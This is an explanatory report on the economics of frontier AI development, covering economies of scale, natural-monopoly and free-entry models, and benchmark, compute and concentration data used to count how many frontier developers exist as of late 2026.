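# Economies of scale, clustering and the number of frontier AI developers

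## What limits the number of firms, and how many frontier AI developers there are

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI system whose abilities are at or very near the best available at the time. The most familiar are the large language models behind ChatGPT (OpenAI), Claude (Anthropic) and Gemini (Google), which answer questions, write text and computer code, and work through long tasks with little help. Few organisations can train such a model. Researchers disagree about how many frontier developers can survive at once, and there are serious arguments for one, a few and many. The number affects prices. It also affects safety, because companies in a close race may skimp on testing, and three companies could probably agree on precautions more easily than thirty.

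A developer uses computing capacity, or compute, mainly for training and inference. In training, it runs huge quantities of text and other data through a neural network on thousands of specialised chips, adjusting the network's internal numbers (its parameters, or weights) until it performs well. This happens before anyone can use the model. Inference means running the finished model to answer users, and each answer uses chip time.

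### Why size can be an advantage

A fixed cost does not depend on how much a firm sells, while a marginal cost is the cost of supplying one more unit. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, divided the costs of an AI model into a large fixed cost for the main training run, a smaller fixed cost each time someone adapts the model to a new use, and a low marginal cost for inference. They cited estimates that the compute used to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023 cost $130 million and that spending on compute for frontier systems had roughly tripled every year.

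Figures like the $130 million cover only the final training run. Developers also pay for trial runs and experiments, which used more of OpenAI's compute in 2024 than its final runs did, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs and progress of AI. So the fixed cost that matters for competition is closer to a whole research budget than to the price of one training run.

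When a firm has a large fixed cost and a low marginal cost, its average cost falls as output grows, because more customers share the fixed cost. Economists call this economies of scale. Korinek and Vipra add economies of scope. The same model can correct prose, plan a holiday and look for errors in code, so a developer can spread its training cost over many markets as well as many customers. But an extra copy of an ordinary computer program costs almost nothing, while the marginal cost of serving an AI model is not negligible. Epoch AI estimates from reported figures that about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to research and training and half to inference. Each answer costs little, but the total is large because about a billion people use the company's products.

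Economies of scale raise the possibility of a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two or more could. Write C(q) for the total cost of producing q units, and let two firms split the market's total output Q into q₁ and q₂. One firm is cheaper than two if

C(Q) < C(q₁) + C(q₂) for every split with q₁ + q₂ = Q and both parts above zero.

In an invented example, developing a model costs $10 billion and serving one subscriber for a year costs $50. A single developer with 100 million subscribers spends $15 billion, or $150 per subscriber. If two developers each build an equally good model and serve 50 million subscribers, they spend $12.5 billion each and $25 billion together, or $250 per subscriber. The extra $10 billion is the cost of developing the second model, and it stays the same however the two firms divide the subscribers. As long as serving one more person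 always costs $50, one firm can serve a market of any size more cheaply than two.

A single firm may stop being the cheapest way to serve a market if firms become harder to run as they grow. Suppose each firm also has a complexity cost that rises with the square of its size and reaches $10 billion at 100 million subscribers. One firm serving 100 million subscribers would then spend $25 billion, while two firms would spend $30 billion in total. At 200 million subscribers, one firm would spend $60 billion and two would spend $50 billion. Two firms become cheaper at about 141 million subscribers, so a market that grows past that size is no longer a natural monopoly. A single firm's average cost stops falling at 100 million subscribers, so between 100 million and 141 million the market is still a natural monopoly even though economies of scale have run out.

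An industry that passes the test can still have more than one firm. In the first example, both developers survive if customers will pay $250, and customers may well prefer that to a monopolist that can charge what it likes. The number of firms that last is closer to the free-entry number, which is the largest number that can each cover their fixed cost when anyone may enter. In one textbook model, this is the square root of the ratio of market revenue to fixed cost. The $10 billion is also partly a choice, since a developer can spend more on research to get ahead of a rival.

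Size can also help on the demand side. With a network effect, a product such as the telephone becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. A basic chatbot has little of this, because its answers are just as useful to someone whose neighbours use a competitor. Data feedback is a different mechanism, in which the developer trains on data from users, such as questions, ratings and corrections, and the better product draws more use. If either effect is strong enough, the market can tip, meaning that nearly all customers end up with one supplier. Korinek and Vipra treat tipping as one of two main worries about competition in AI. The other is ownership ties between model developers and the companies that supply them or distribute their models.

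### Crowding into one place

Concentration in a few firms is different from concentration in a few places. Agglomeration is the gathering of an industry's firms and workers in one place, together with the gains they get from it. The English economist Alfred Marshall traced those gains to three sources in his *Principles of Economics* (1890).

One of Marshall's sources is a shared labour pool. An engineer who leaves a job can find another without moving house, and a company that suddenly needs twenty specialists can find them within commuting distance. Another is shared suppliers, since fifty small firms together can keep a specialised toolmaker or law practice busy when one alone could not. The last is knowledge spillover, in which know-how reaches other firms without their paying its full cost. People change employers or talk about work after hours, and the secrets of the trade end up, in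 Marshall's phrase, "in the air".

All three gains come from being near other firms, and a small firm can get them as easily as a large one. Hundreds of diamond firms do business within a few streets of Antwerp. Boeing and Airbus sell nearly all the world's large passenger jets, yet their main assembly lines are an ocean apart, near Seattle and in Toulouse. So we can't infer how many frontier AI developers there can be from the fact alone that OpenAI and Anthropic both have their headquarters in San Francisco. Korinek and Vipra point out that researchers generally want to work where they have the compute for cutting-edge models. This resembles Marshall's labour pool, but it draws talent to particular firms, wherever they are.

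### Who has the best model

Counts of frontier developers in late 2026 range from two to about twenty, depending on the definition. The lowest counts include only the developers with the best models.

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models from all the main developers, combines nine tests of knowledge, coding, science and office work into a single Intelligence Index. Anthropic has the top score, 65 (Artificial Analysis, *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra follows at about 62 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 60 (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 17 November 2026).

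This order is not very stable. On 27 October, Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places in Artificial Analysis's index (2026), and Google's best model was eight points behind the leader. In August, SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company, formerly xAI) drew level with OpenAI and trailed only Anthropic, according to Artificial Analysis's *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026). That ranking used an older version of the index, whose scores can't be compared with November's. Within about three months, four developers had a fair claim to be at or near the front.

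The choice of tests matters as much as the date. In October, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 12 points behind the leading model. Artificial Analysis classes it as an open-weight model, meaning one whose parameters anyone can download, although Moonshot had not yet released them. On the previous version of the index, the best open-weight model had been only 3 points behind. Most of the apparent widening came when the index switched to a new, harder set of questions. Anthropic's models led four of the nine tests, OpenAI's led two, and Google's, Meta's and Moonshot's led one each. If a frontier developer is defined as one with the best model on at least one test, there are five.

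Other measures give a similar picture but differ somewhat on which developers belong in the leading group. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks on one scale. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models tied at 169 in October, while Google's scored 166, level with another of Anthropic's top models. This put Google closer to the leading group than the other index did in the same week. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported that those two models held the top two places on Epoch's scale by November. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on GDPx, a set of 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology. Parekh (2026), in the commentary newsletter *AI*, calls the frontier "a two-horse race".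 That is defensible if only first place counts, but it somewhat understates the position of Google, which was three points behind second place on Epoch's index in October. None of these rankings covers models that developers keep for internal use, so the true order could be different.

### Who has the compute

Chips are harder to get than good test scores, and they are a better indicator of which developers can keep competing. Epoch AI estimated how much compute five developers were using at the end of 2025 for research, training and inference combined. The estimates are in H100 equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip.

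| Developer | Median estimate (H100 equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The largest user has less than three times the compute of the smallest. OpenAI's compute grew about seventeenfold in two years, a pace at which compute triples in well under a year.

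These estimates vary widely in quality, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) acknowledges. OpenAI's figure is the firmest. The company disclosed that its data centres drew about 1.9 gigawatts, and Epoch converted that power into chips using the mix of processors Nvidia was selling. A separate calculation from OpenAI's cloud bills gave 1.64 million, close to the main estimate. Anthropic's figure starts from an OpenAI memo to investors, which estimated Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. That would be about three quarters of OpenAI's power, yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud computing that year. Cheaper chips or rapid growth late in the year might explain the gap. For Google and Meta, the difficulty is deciding which chips to count, since both also run enormous numbers of them for advertising, cloud customers and other uses, and outsiders can only guess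 what share goes to frontier AI.

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. They rent it from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, and SpaceX has begun renting capacity to both Anthropic and Google. A developer can therefore reach the frontier without building its own data centres, but only if another company, sometimes a competitor, agrees to lease it the chips.

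Epoch chose the five developers in its data in advance and included no Chinese company, so the data do not show that exactly five developers have frontier-scale compute. The figures are also nearly a year old, and OpenAI alone planned to triple its compute spending in 2026, to about $50 billion.

### Shares of use and of releases

Economists usually measure how concentrated a market is with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage market share. The index ranges from near 0 for a market with many small firms to 10,000 for a market with only one. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same value. US competition agencies consider a market highly concentrated if its HHI is above 1,800.

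Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculated or compiled three such indices for AI models, mostly for comparison with the far more concentrated markets for chips and minerals. The table also includes a fourth, calculated from Epoch's median estimates as if the five developers were the whole field.

| What the shares measure | Period | HHI | Equal-sized equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
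| Compute, among five developers | end of 2025 | about 2,220 | 4.5 firms |
| Usage on OpenRouter | 20 July 2026 | about 1,150 | 8.7 firms |
| Models released, by developer | 2025 | about 490 | 20 firms |
| Models released, by nationality of developer | January to July 2026 | about 5,539 | 1.8 countries |

Akimitsu concludes from the usage figure, and from the lower figure by developer, that the model market is the least concentrated part of the AI supply chain. The usage figure comes from OpenRouter, a platform where programmers can use one account to send requests to models from many companies. On the day Akimitsu took the data, the largest provider had 19% of the traffic and every other provider had less than 16%. The data leave out people who use the ChatGPT app or Gemini inside Google's own products, and businesses such as a bank with a direct contract with Anthropic. OpenRouter also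 attracts customers who like to shop around, and they are the least likely to settle on one supplier. Chinese open-weight models had about 66% of the activity on the platform, which is not a measure of their share of the world's AI use. Akimitsu acknowledges that the usage figure is a snapshot of one platform and not a census.

A full count would probably show a more concentrated market, though recent shares of the whole market are hard to find. Korinek and Vipra reproduce estimates of spending on generative AI at the end of 2023, which gave OpenAI 39%, Microsoft 30% and Google 7%. Those three shares alone produce an index of about 2,470. But Microsoft was selling products built on OpenAI's models, and counting its share as OpenAI's raises the index to about 4,810.

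The figure of 490 is also flawed because it gives every release equal weight, so a company that releases ten middling models counts for more than one that releases two excellent ones. Epoch's database, from which Akimitsu took the numbers, lists 164 "frontier" models for 2025, far more than could have been at or near the best at any moment. An index built on such a list measures how many organisations are active in the field, but it is a poor measure of how many could replace the leader if it disappeared.

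The index by nationality is much higher because it combines the shares of all American developers, and likewise those of all Chinese developers. Merging two shares always raises the sum of squares, and two countries with half the models each would give 5,000. The value of 5,539 is based on only 23 models from part of a year, and Akimitsu marks it as provisional. In 2025, the last complete year, Chinese organisations released 48% of the models and American ones 41%, which gives roughly 4,000, still high by the agencies' standard. The index by nationality is relevant to whether two governments could together regulate nearly every developer, but it doesn't show how many companies compete.

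### A working list

The chart of current models that accompanies Artificial Analysis' results for Fable 5.2 includes sixteen developers: Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, InclusionAI, Meta, Mistral, Moonshot (under the name Kimi), Nvidia, OpenAI, Reflection, SpaceXAI, Tencent, Thinking Machines, Xiaomi and Z.ai. Their models' scores vary widely. In October, the leading model scored 58 on Artificial Analysis' index, while the best models with weights available for download, from DeepSeek and Z.ai, each scored 32. Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's lesser models, scored 36.

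Sixteen developers had passed the original GPT-4 by November 2024, according to Korinek and Vipra. About a year earlier, OpenAI had been alone in the lead. The increase partly reflected growing competition, but GPT-4 was by then a year and a half old, and a count against a fixed standard can only go up as the technology spreads. The trend is much less clear when developers are measured against the moving frontier. Korinek and Vipra's table of the leading group in 2024 lists four developers (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic), whose models were close enough that users preferred the top model's answer to the fourth's only about 58% of the time.

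As of December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are clearly frontier developers, since each has both a leading model and the compute to train the next one. SpaceXAI and Meta have the compute but only intermittently have a model that could be called leading, and Moonshot AI has come closest to the frontier among the Chinese developers. The count is therefore three by a strict standard and about six by a generous one. The list can change quickly. SpaceXAI's score on the old index rose 23 points between Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.6, with the last 5 points gained in little more than a month.

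## The case that costs favour a single developer

Narechania (2022) made the natural-monopoly argument about machine-learning systems in general, before ChatGPT was released, in *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly*. The argument starts from economies of scale, since training is expensive and each query afterwards is cheap. Goldstein and Salib (2026), who reject the argument in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, quote Narechania's term for this, "computationally subadditive". Economists call costs subadditive when they pass the previous section's test for a natural monopoly.

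Narechania also argued that the company with the first product on the market can learn from real customers' data before any competitor can, and that these data are more recent and relevant than what a newcomer can find elsewhere.

Narechania concluded only that some machine-learning applications may be natural monopolies, particularly where development and computing costs are high and network effects are strong. He also conceded that the fixed costs of ordinary software are trivial compared with those of a power plant and an electric grid, so competition between software firms wastes little even in a market that qualifies as a natural monopoly. But OpenAI alone planned to spend about $50 billion on compute for research and inference in 2026, so frontier AI is now much closer to the power grid than to ordinary software. An interview summary, *Key Legal Insights from Professor Tejas Narechania*,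 describes market forces that lead towards a natural monopoly or a "natural oligopoly", in which a few firms remain.

Vipra and Korinek (2023) argued that costs favour a single developer for large general-purpose models in particular, in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, the first draft of the paper that became *Concentrating Intelligence*. They found a tendency towards natural monopoly among the most capable models and expected intense competition among less capable ones. The existence of a dozen companies with weaker models is therefore not evidence against their view.

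### The argument in steps

Narechania's work and the two versions of Korinek and Vipra's paper together give an argument with nine steps.

1. Training a frontier model costs a great deal, however many people use it. (Cost)
2. Serving one more user costs little by comparison, so average cost falls as a developer grows. (Cost)
3. The same model can do many kinds of work, so a developer can spread its training cost over many markets. (Cost)
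4. Staying at the frontier takes more and more compute, data and skilled staff, which are scarce and which the leaders already have. (Cost)
5. A developer with a better model can use it to speed up research on the next one. (Cost)
6. Users generate data that improve a product, and the developer that attracts them first gets the data first. (Demand)
7. Users are slow to switch to a competitor. (Demand)
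8. Developers accept low prices and heavy losses in the hope of winning the market, until the weaker ones give up. (Conduct)
9. The survivors merge or sign exclusive deals with suppliers and distributors, which makes it harder for anyone else to enter. (Conduct)

If the first three steps are right, a single developer is the cheapest arrangement. But the argument needs some of the later steps to show that any developer would go out of business.

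### Five conditions for a natural monopoly

In *Evaluating Natural Monopoly Conditions in the AI Foundation Model Market* (2024), Schmid, Sytsma and Shenk of RAND, an American research organisation, listed five conditions for a natural monopoly, adapted them to how developers build models, and applied them to the market at the time. The conditions are product homogeneity, economies of scale, sunk cost, network effects and economies of scope. According to *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), RAND concluded overall that the market has relevant characteristics of a natural monopoly. This is weaker than finding that it is one, and other evidence suggests that some of the conditions hold much better than others.

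Products are homogeneous if customers regard them as interchangeable. If customers don't, a second firm is offering something new rather than just repeating the first firm's work. Korinek and Vipra calculated that in November 2024 users preferred the top model's answer to the second-ranked model's only about 55% of the time, so the leading models looked close to interchangeable. They look less so in late 2026, when five developers each lead on at least one of Artificial Analysis's nine tests.

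Schmid, Sytsma and Shenk counted compute acquisition, training data and research as fixed costs, and inference as a less significant variable cost. Their judgement that inference is less significant is outdated, since inference took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025. A large inference bill makes the saving from having only one developer smaller relative to total cost, though it doesn't by itself make two developers cheaper than one.

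A sunk cost is one that a firm can't recover by closing and selling its assets. The wages and electricity that go into a training run are sunk. Chips are only partly sunk, because their owner can rent them out, as SpaceX does to Anthropic and Google. Sunk costs discourage entry because a newcomer that fails loses the money, and because an established developer that has already paid for its model will keep selling at any price above marginal cost.

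Network effects are the weakest of the five. Vipra and Korinek judged them minor compared with economies of scale, but found some in the data that users generate and in the tutorials and tips that people write mainly for the most popular model.

Economies of scope exist when one firm can make two products for less than two specialists would spend. If C(x, y) is the cost of making x of one product and y of the other, the condition is C(x, y) < C(x, 0) + C(0, y). Suppose a general model costs $10 billion to develop, and adapting it costs $200 million for law and another $200 million for medicine. One developer can serve both fields for $10.4 billion, while two specialists that each start from scratch spend a total of $20.4 billion. The developer may not have to pay for all the adaptation. In an example from Vipra and Korinek, a healthcare provider adapts GPT-4 with its own records of past treatment.

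In most industries a small firm can survive in a niche. If a general model is as good as a specialised one in every field, few niches remain, and Vipra and Korinek write that developers may in the limit "compete for the entire economy". But a market that large also brings in more revenue, which allows more developers to cover their fixed costs. So economies of scope reduce the number of developers that society needs and may increase the number that can survive. The specialists in the example would also do much better if they could start from an open-weight model.

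### Compute, data and talent

According to Korinek and Vipra, the leading developers increased the compute used for their frontier models about fourfold every year for fifteen years. They were willing to do so partly because scaling laws let them predict how much a model would improve with more training compute. According to the 2023 draft, the cost of compute was not high enough to stop newcomers from matching existing models for long, and the real barrier was the cost of building a better model.

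Data were becoming scarcer too. Korinek and Vipra cite a finding that 79% of American news sites blocked the programs that OpenAI used to collect text. Companies such as Google and Meta have huge stores of their own data. A developer without such a store can have models generate training data or practise in simulated environments, but both take compute, so a shortage of data increases its need for chips.

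According to the talent argument, few people know how to build a frontier model. It takes years to train more of them, and most already work for the leading developers. A newcomer has to pay a premium to hire them, especially if it has less compute to offer. Good engineers also find ways to train models with less compute, so they are worth more to a developer with a large computing bill.

Expensive chips raise costs for the largest developer as well as for smaller ones, so a shortage is not in itself an economy of scale. Scarce inputs reduce the number of developers only if some can get them on better terms than others, or if there aren't enough for everyone. Much of this part of the argument therefore bears more on which developers are likely to lead than on how many there can be. Talent is a partial exception. Korinek and Vipra report that researchers at frontier developers gain from working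 with one another, so one large laboratory might get more out of the same people than two smaller ones.

### Why a second model counts as waste

In a footnote, Vipra and Korinek write that a single producer would be efficient in an ideal world, because several training runs for the same tasks duplicate costs. The reasoning depends on the fact that a trained model can serve any number of people, as long as there are chips to run it on. A bakery that buys a second oven can bake more bread, but if a second model does only what the first could do, society has paid twice for the same ability.

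In the previous section's example, a second developer adds $10 billion to a total cost of $15 billion, an increase of two thirds. If serving a subscriber cost $500 a year instead of $50, the total for one developer would be $60 billion, and a second developer would increase it by only a sixth. The waste is $10 billion in both cases, but it is much easier to tolerate when serving each subscriber costs more.

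A single producer would have a great deal of market power, so Vipra and Korinek don't conclude that a monopoly would be best in practice. Some of the duplicated spending also leads to progress, because a developer with competitors has more reason than a monopolist to release improvements quickly. OpenAI repeatedly released an improved model soon after a competitor took first place in a popular ranking, as Google DeepMind did in August 2024.

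### Fierce competition and market tipping

The 2023 draft described a market in which GPT-4 was well ahead. By November 2024 this was no longer true. All four leading developers had released or updated their best model within the previous three months. The cost of generating a given amount of text with OpenAI's models had fallen by 92% in less than twenty months, and many observers thought the leaders' prices barely covered their variable costs. Korinek and Vipra compared this to Bertrand competition, the textbook case in which firms with identical products undercut one another until price equals marginal cost.

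In the previous section's first example, two developers spent $10 billion each on equally good models and broke even at $250 per subscriber. If customers see no difference between the models, a developer that drops its price to $249 wins all 100 million subscribers and makes $9.9 billion. Its rival can then charge $248, and the undercutting can continue until the price reaches $50 and each developer loses its entire $10 billion. If one of them gives up, the other can cover its costs at $150. A developer is likely to give up before paying for the next model, since it has already spent the money for the current one.

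The natural-monopoly view predicts a price war when a market has more developers than it can support. Korinek and Vipra cite the digital platforms of the early 2000s as a precedent. Many companies entered those markets and lost money for years, each hoping to earn a monopolist's profits later. When the losses became unsustainable, one platform or a few survived. Korinek and Vipra attribute this outcome, known as market tipping, to economies of scale and scope, network effects, data feedback and users' reluctance to switch.

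Economies of scale and scope appear to be about as large in AI as they were for platforms, and the costs of frontier AI are rising much faster than platform costs did. Network effects are far smaller in AI, and user data help but are not the main source of better models. In both industries, users' reluctance to switch protects an established leader.

AI also has a feedback loop that platforms lacked. More than a quarter of Google's new code came from AI in 2024, and a developer with better internal models than its competitors can make faster progress on the next version. Unless further progress becomes difficult too quickly, its lead will grow. This could leave a single developer even in a market with enough revenue to support ten.

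The rising cost of frontier models reduces the number of developers that a market of a given size can support, but the market is also growing. In the textbook formula for the number of firms under free entry, the two effects cancel out if fixed costs and revenue grow at the same rate. If fixed costs tripled in a year while revenue doubled, the number of firms would fall by about 18%. Korinek and Vipra thought it unclear whether costs or the market would grow faster.

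Low prices fit their explanation, but they are equally consistent with a market that will stay competitive. Developers leaving the market would be better evidence, and some did leave in 2024. Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection AI, including its co-founders, and paid $650 million to license its technology. Amazon and Google made similar deals with Adept and Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra suspect that the growing cost of frontier models was an important reason. However, the number of leading developers has not clearly fallen. They counted four in 2024, and the count in December 2026 is between three and six. One of the original four, xAI, had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. This evidence weakens the prediction but does not refute it, because two years is a short time compared with the contests between platforms.

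Korinek and Vipra became more cautious. *AI monopolies*, Economic Policy's summary of their study, warned that the market for the most advanced models might become "extremely concentrated". The abstract of the November 2024 version said only that economies of scale and scope might tend to increase concentration in future.

### Vertical integration

Vertical integration joins companies at different stages of production. A model developer can integrate upstream, with suppliers of chips, cloud computing or data, or downstream, with the companies that bring its models to customers. Google does both by designing its own AI chips, training on data from YouTube and putting its models into Gmail.

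The danger is foreclosure, in which a company that controls something essential keeps it from competitors or charges them more for it. Korinek and Vipra worried about Microsoft, which was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and had begun to develop competing models. Microsoft could in principle have cut off the compute that OpenAI needed. That danger has receded because OpenAI now rents from other cloud companies too. Exclusive terms can also keep funding from competitors, as when OpenAI insisted in October 2024 that new investors not back its rivals.

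In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) extended the concern to the whole supply chain, parts of which they describe as monopolistic or oligopolistic. A developer that depends on one chipmaker or cloud company may have to accept that company's terms, even if the market for models is competitive.

Integration can also lower prices. When two separate companies each add a profit margin, the customer pays both, so a merged company may charge less. The effect on the number of developers is also unclear. Microsoft put close to $14 billion into OpenAI, while Alphabet and Amazon invested in Anthropic. These investments gave the large companies influence, but they also helped the two startups pay for frontier training. If several large technology companies each want a developer of their own, vertical integration will tend to produce a few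 developers rather than one.

### Which steps rest on older facts

Goldstein and Salib point out that all of these works predate two changes. One is the spread of reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, in which a model practises on problems with checkable answers. The other is the arrival of cheap Chinese open-weight models that are nearly as good as the best. The last version of Korinek and Vipra's paper came out just as both changes were beginning.

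Reinforcement learning matters most for the step about user data. A developer can now improve a model by building better practice problems, which doesn't require many customers. But this practice uses compute, and Vipra and Korinek noted in 2023 that simulated training makes computing power a more important barrier to entry. The change therefore weakens the argument from user data but may strengthen the argument from costs. Reasoning models also produce long workings before they answer, so each query costs more to serve and the contrast between costly training and cheap queries is less sharp.

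The cheap models bear on the claim that training costs keep newcomers out. DeepSeek reported spending just over $5 million to train its V3 model in late 2024, not counting earlier research. V3 was considerably better than GPT-4, which had cost more than $100 million. Vipra and Korinek had expected strong competition behind the frontier, so a good second-rank model does not contradict them. Their argument is weakened only if customers are content with such models and won't pay enough extra for the best one. Goldstein and Salib base their reply on this point.

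The step about early leads is also dated. In 2023, Vipra and Korinek thought much of the apparent recent progress might have come from turning research into products rather than from better technology. They inferred that a leader could keep its position, but only by spending heavily on products, marketing and distribution. Models have since improved so quickly that a well-marketed product can fall behind within months. The steps about economies of scope, AI-assisted research and vertical integration depend much less on how models learn or on what DeepSeek spent.

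## The case for three or four developers

A large market may bring in enough revenue to pay for some duplication among developers, even if having only one would be cheapest. In the February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Anthropic's chief executive told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he expected the industry to have "three, maybe four" companies, as cloud computing does, rather than a monopoly.

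Amodei argues that monopolies such as Facebook's usually come from network effects, while very high costs of entry usually leave an industry with a few firms. He puts AI in the second group. Even if an investor gave a newcomer $100 billion to challenge the existing developers, it would have to match skills they have spent years building, and its entry would push down profit margins, making the market less attractive.

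The cloud comparison shows that an industry can settle at a few firms, but it is weak evidence for any particular number because it is only one industry, and Amodei chose it. He also thinks AI models differ more than cloud services do, since Claude, GPT and Gemini are good at different types of coding and have different styles. Firms that sell different things compete less on price, so if he is right, AI should have room for more firms than cloud computing does.

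Amodei also has an interest in this forecast, since Anthropic would presumably be one of the three or four developers. A forecast of a few lasting companies with healthy margins is good news for Anthropic's investors, and a forecast of no monopoly is convenient when competition authorities are watching. But he named the textbook model he was using, Cournot competition, so we can check how much of the forecast follows from it.

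### The free-entry number

In Cournot competition, each firm decides how much to produce, and the price settles at whatever level sells the total. This model is a reasonable first approximation for AI because developers have to commit to data centres before they know demand. It is not exact, because a developer with disappointing sales can use its spare chips for research.

Suppose customers spend a fixed total S each year, whatever the price. There are n identical firms, each with a marginal cost of c per unit, and together they sell Q units at a price p = S/Q. A firm that sells one more unit gains the price of that unit but lowers the price of all its other units. With equal market shares, the extra revenue is p(1 − 1/n), and the firm expands until this equals its marginal cost:

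p(1 − 1/n) = c, so (p − c)/p = 1/n.

The left side of the second equation is the gross margin, the share of revenue that remains after marginal costs. Each firm has revenue of S/n and keeps 1/n of it, so its gross profit is S/n². If it also has a fixed cost F, it can survive only if S/n² is at least F. The free-entry number is therefore the largest whole number no greater than

n = √(S/F).

With S = $200 billion a year and F = $10 billion a year, the square root of S/F is about 4.5, so four firms survive, each earning $12.5 billion before its fixed cost. If a fifth entered, each would earn only $8 billion, which is less than its fixed cost. If both numbers rose tenfold, to $2 trillion and $100 billion, the ratio would be the same and there would still be four firms, each earning $125 billion before its fixed cost. If only spending rose tenfold, there would be room for 14 firms, and if only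 the fixed cost did, there would be room for one. The forecast of three or four therefore depends on development costs and revenue growing at roughly similar rates.

The square root appears because a new firm takes customers from the others and also lowers the price for everyone. With a fixed cost of $10 billion, a market needs $40 billion of spending to support two firms, $90 billion for three, $160 billion for four and $250 billion for five. *Vertical Product Differentiation and Competition in the Supermarket Industry* (Ellickson, 2000) describes some evidence for this pattern from work by the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Peter Reiss on isolated rural markets in the United States. They found that the number of firms grew more slowly than the market at first. After three to five firms had entered, further entry no longer made price competition tougher, and the number of firms grew in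 proportion to the market. If AI followed the same pattern, the square-root formula would be about right for a handful of developers but would underestimate larger numbers.

### Why fiercer competition leaves fewer firms

Under free entry, tougher price competition leads to fewer firms, because firms that earn less on each sale need more sales to cover their fixed costs. In the table, S is $200 billion and F is $10 billion throughout, and only the way the firms compete changes.

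| How firms compete | Gross margin | Number that can survive |
|---|---|---|
| Price war between identical products | zero with two or more firms | 1 |
| Cournot competition | 1/n | 4 |
| Margin stays at 50% whatever the number | 50% | 10 |
| Margin stays at 75% whatever the number | 75% | 15 |

The first row is Bertrand competition, in which a second firm that foresees the price war stays out. In the last two rows, entry doesn't affect the margin, so firms keep entering until each one's share of the gross profit falls to $10 billion. The same costs and market can therefore support one firm or fifteen, depending on how entry affects the margin.

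### Where the rest of the margin comes from

In an example with round numbers, Amodei supposed that a model costs $1 billion to train, brings in $4 billion of revenue the next year and needs $1 billion of inference. Its gross margin is 75%, and it makes $2 billion after the cost of training. But the Cournot formula gives a margin of only 33% with three firms and 25% with four. At a 33% margin, $1 billion of inference would bring in $1.5 billion of revenue, and the model would lose $500 million.

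One way to close the gap is to drop the assumption that total spending is fixed. Let ε be the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which use of AI falls when all developers raise their prices by 1%. The Cournot margin becomes 1/(nε). For three firms to have a margin of 75%, ε must be about 0.44, so a 10% price rise across the industry would reduce use by only about 4%. Such a small drop is possible if AI replaces far more expensive human work, but less plausible for casual use.

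Differentiation can also explain the gap. If each developer has customers who particularly want its model, it can set its price somewhat like a small monopolist. A 75% margin then requires that a developer would lose only about 13% of its sales if it alone raised its price by 10%. This condition is hard to meet because programmers can often switch models by changing a setting, although the leading models have become more distinct since the price cuts of 2024.

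High margins are another problem for the forecast because they attract new firms. Amodei described a steady state in which a company spends $100 billion a year on compute, half on training and half on inference that supports $150 billion of revenue. That leaves a profit of $50 billion, a third of revenue. In the basic Cournot model, three firms can't sustain that margin, because a fourth can enter and cover its costs once their profit exceeds about 15% of revenue. The forecast therefore depends on a barrier to entry that money alone can't overcome. Amodei proposes one, saying that a newcomer would also have to match the existing companies' skill. But researchers can change employers, which makes skill a less secure barrier than a patent or an exclusive licence.

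Patel objected that there were already three leading firms and none was making a profit. Amodei replied that each model makes money, but the company loses money because it is spending $10 billion on the next model while the current one earns $2 billion. He expects this to change when training budgets can no longer grow much faster than the economy. Patel then suggested that a developer that stopped training new models would keep its margin for only about two months, because customers will pay a high price only for a model better than the alternatives. If so, a developer's fixed cost depends partly on what its rivals spend, an important effect that the free-entry formula omits by taking F as given.

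### When firms choose their fixed costs

The economist John Sutton distinguished two kinds of sunk cost in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991). Technology sets exogenous sunk costs, such as the cost of the smallest efficient factory. Endogenous sunk costs, such as advertising and research, are amounts that firms choose to spend to make customers willing to pay more. In Sutton's theory, when a market with endogenous sunk costs grows, firms may respond by spending more, which can use up the revenue that would otherwise have supported new entrants.

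A simple version starts with customers who all buy whichever product offers the most quality per dollar. Quality, u, is measured by what people will pay, so a product with twice the quality can sell at twice the price. Firms decide whether to enter, then choose their quality, and finally compete in quantities as before. Marginal cost is the same at every quality. If n − 1 firms have quality v and the remaining firm chooses u, that firm's gross profit is

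S × [1 − (n − 1)/(1 + (n − 1)u/v)]².

When u equals v, this reduces to the earlier result, S/n². If the firms start with equal quality, one that improves its product by 1% raises its gross profit by about 2(n − 1)²/n per cent, which is 2.7% with three firms and 4.5% with four.

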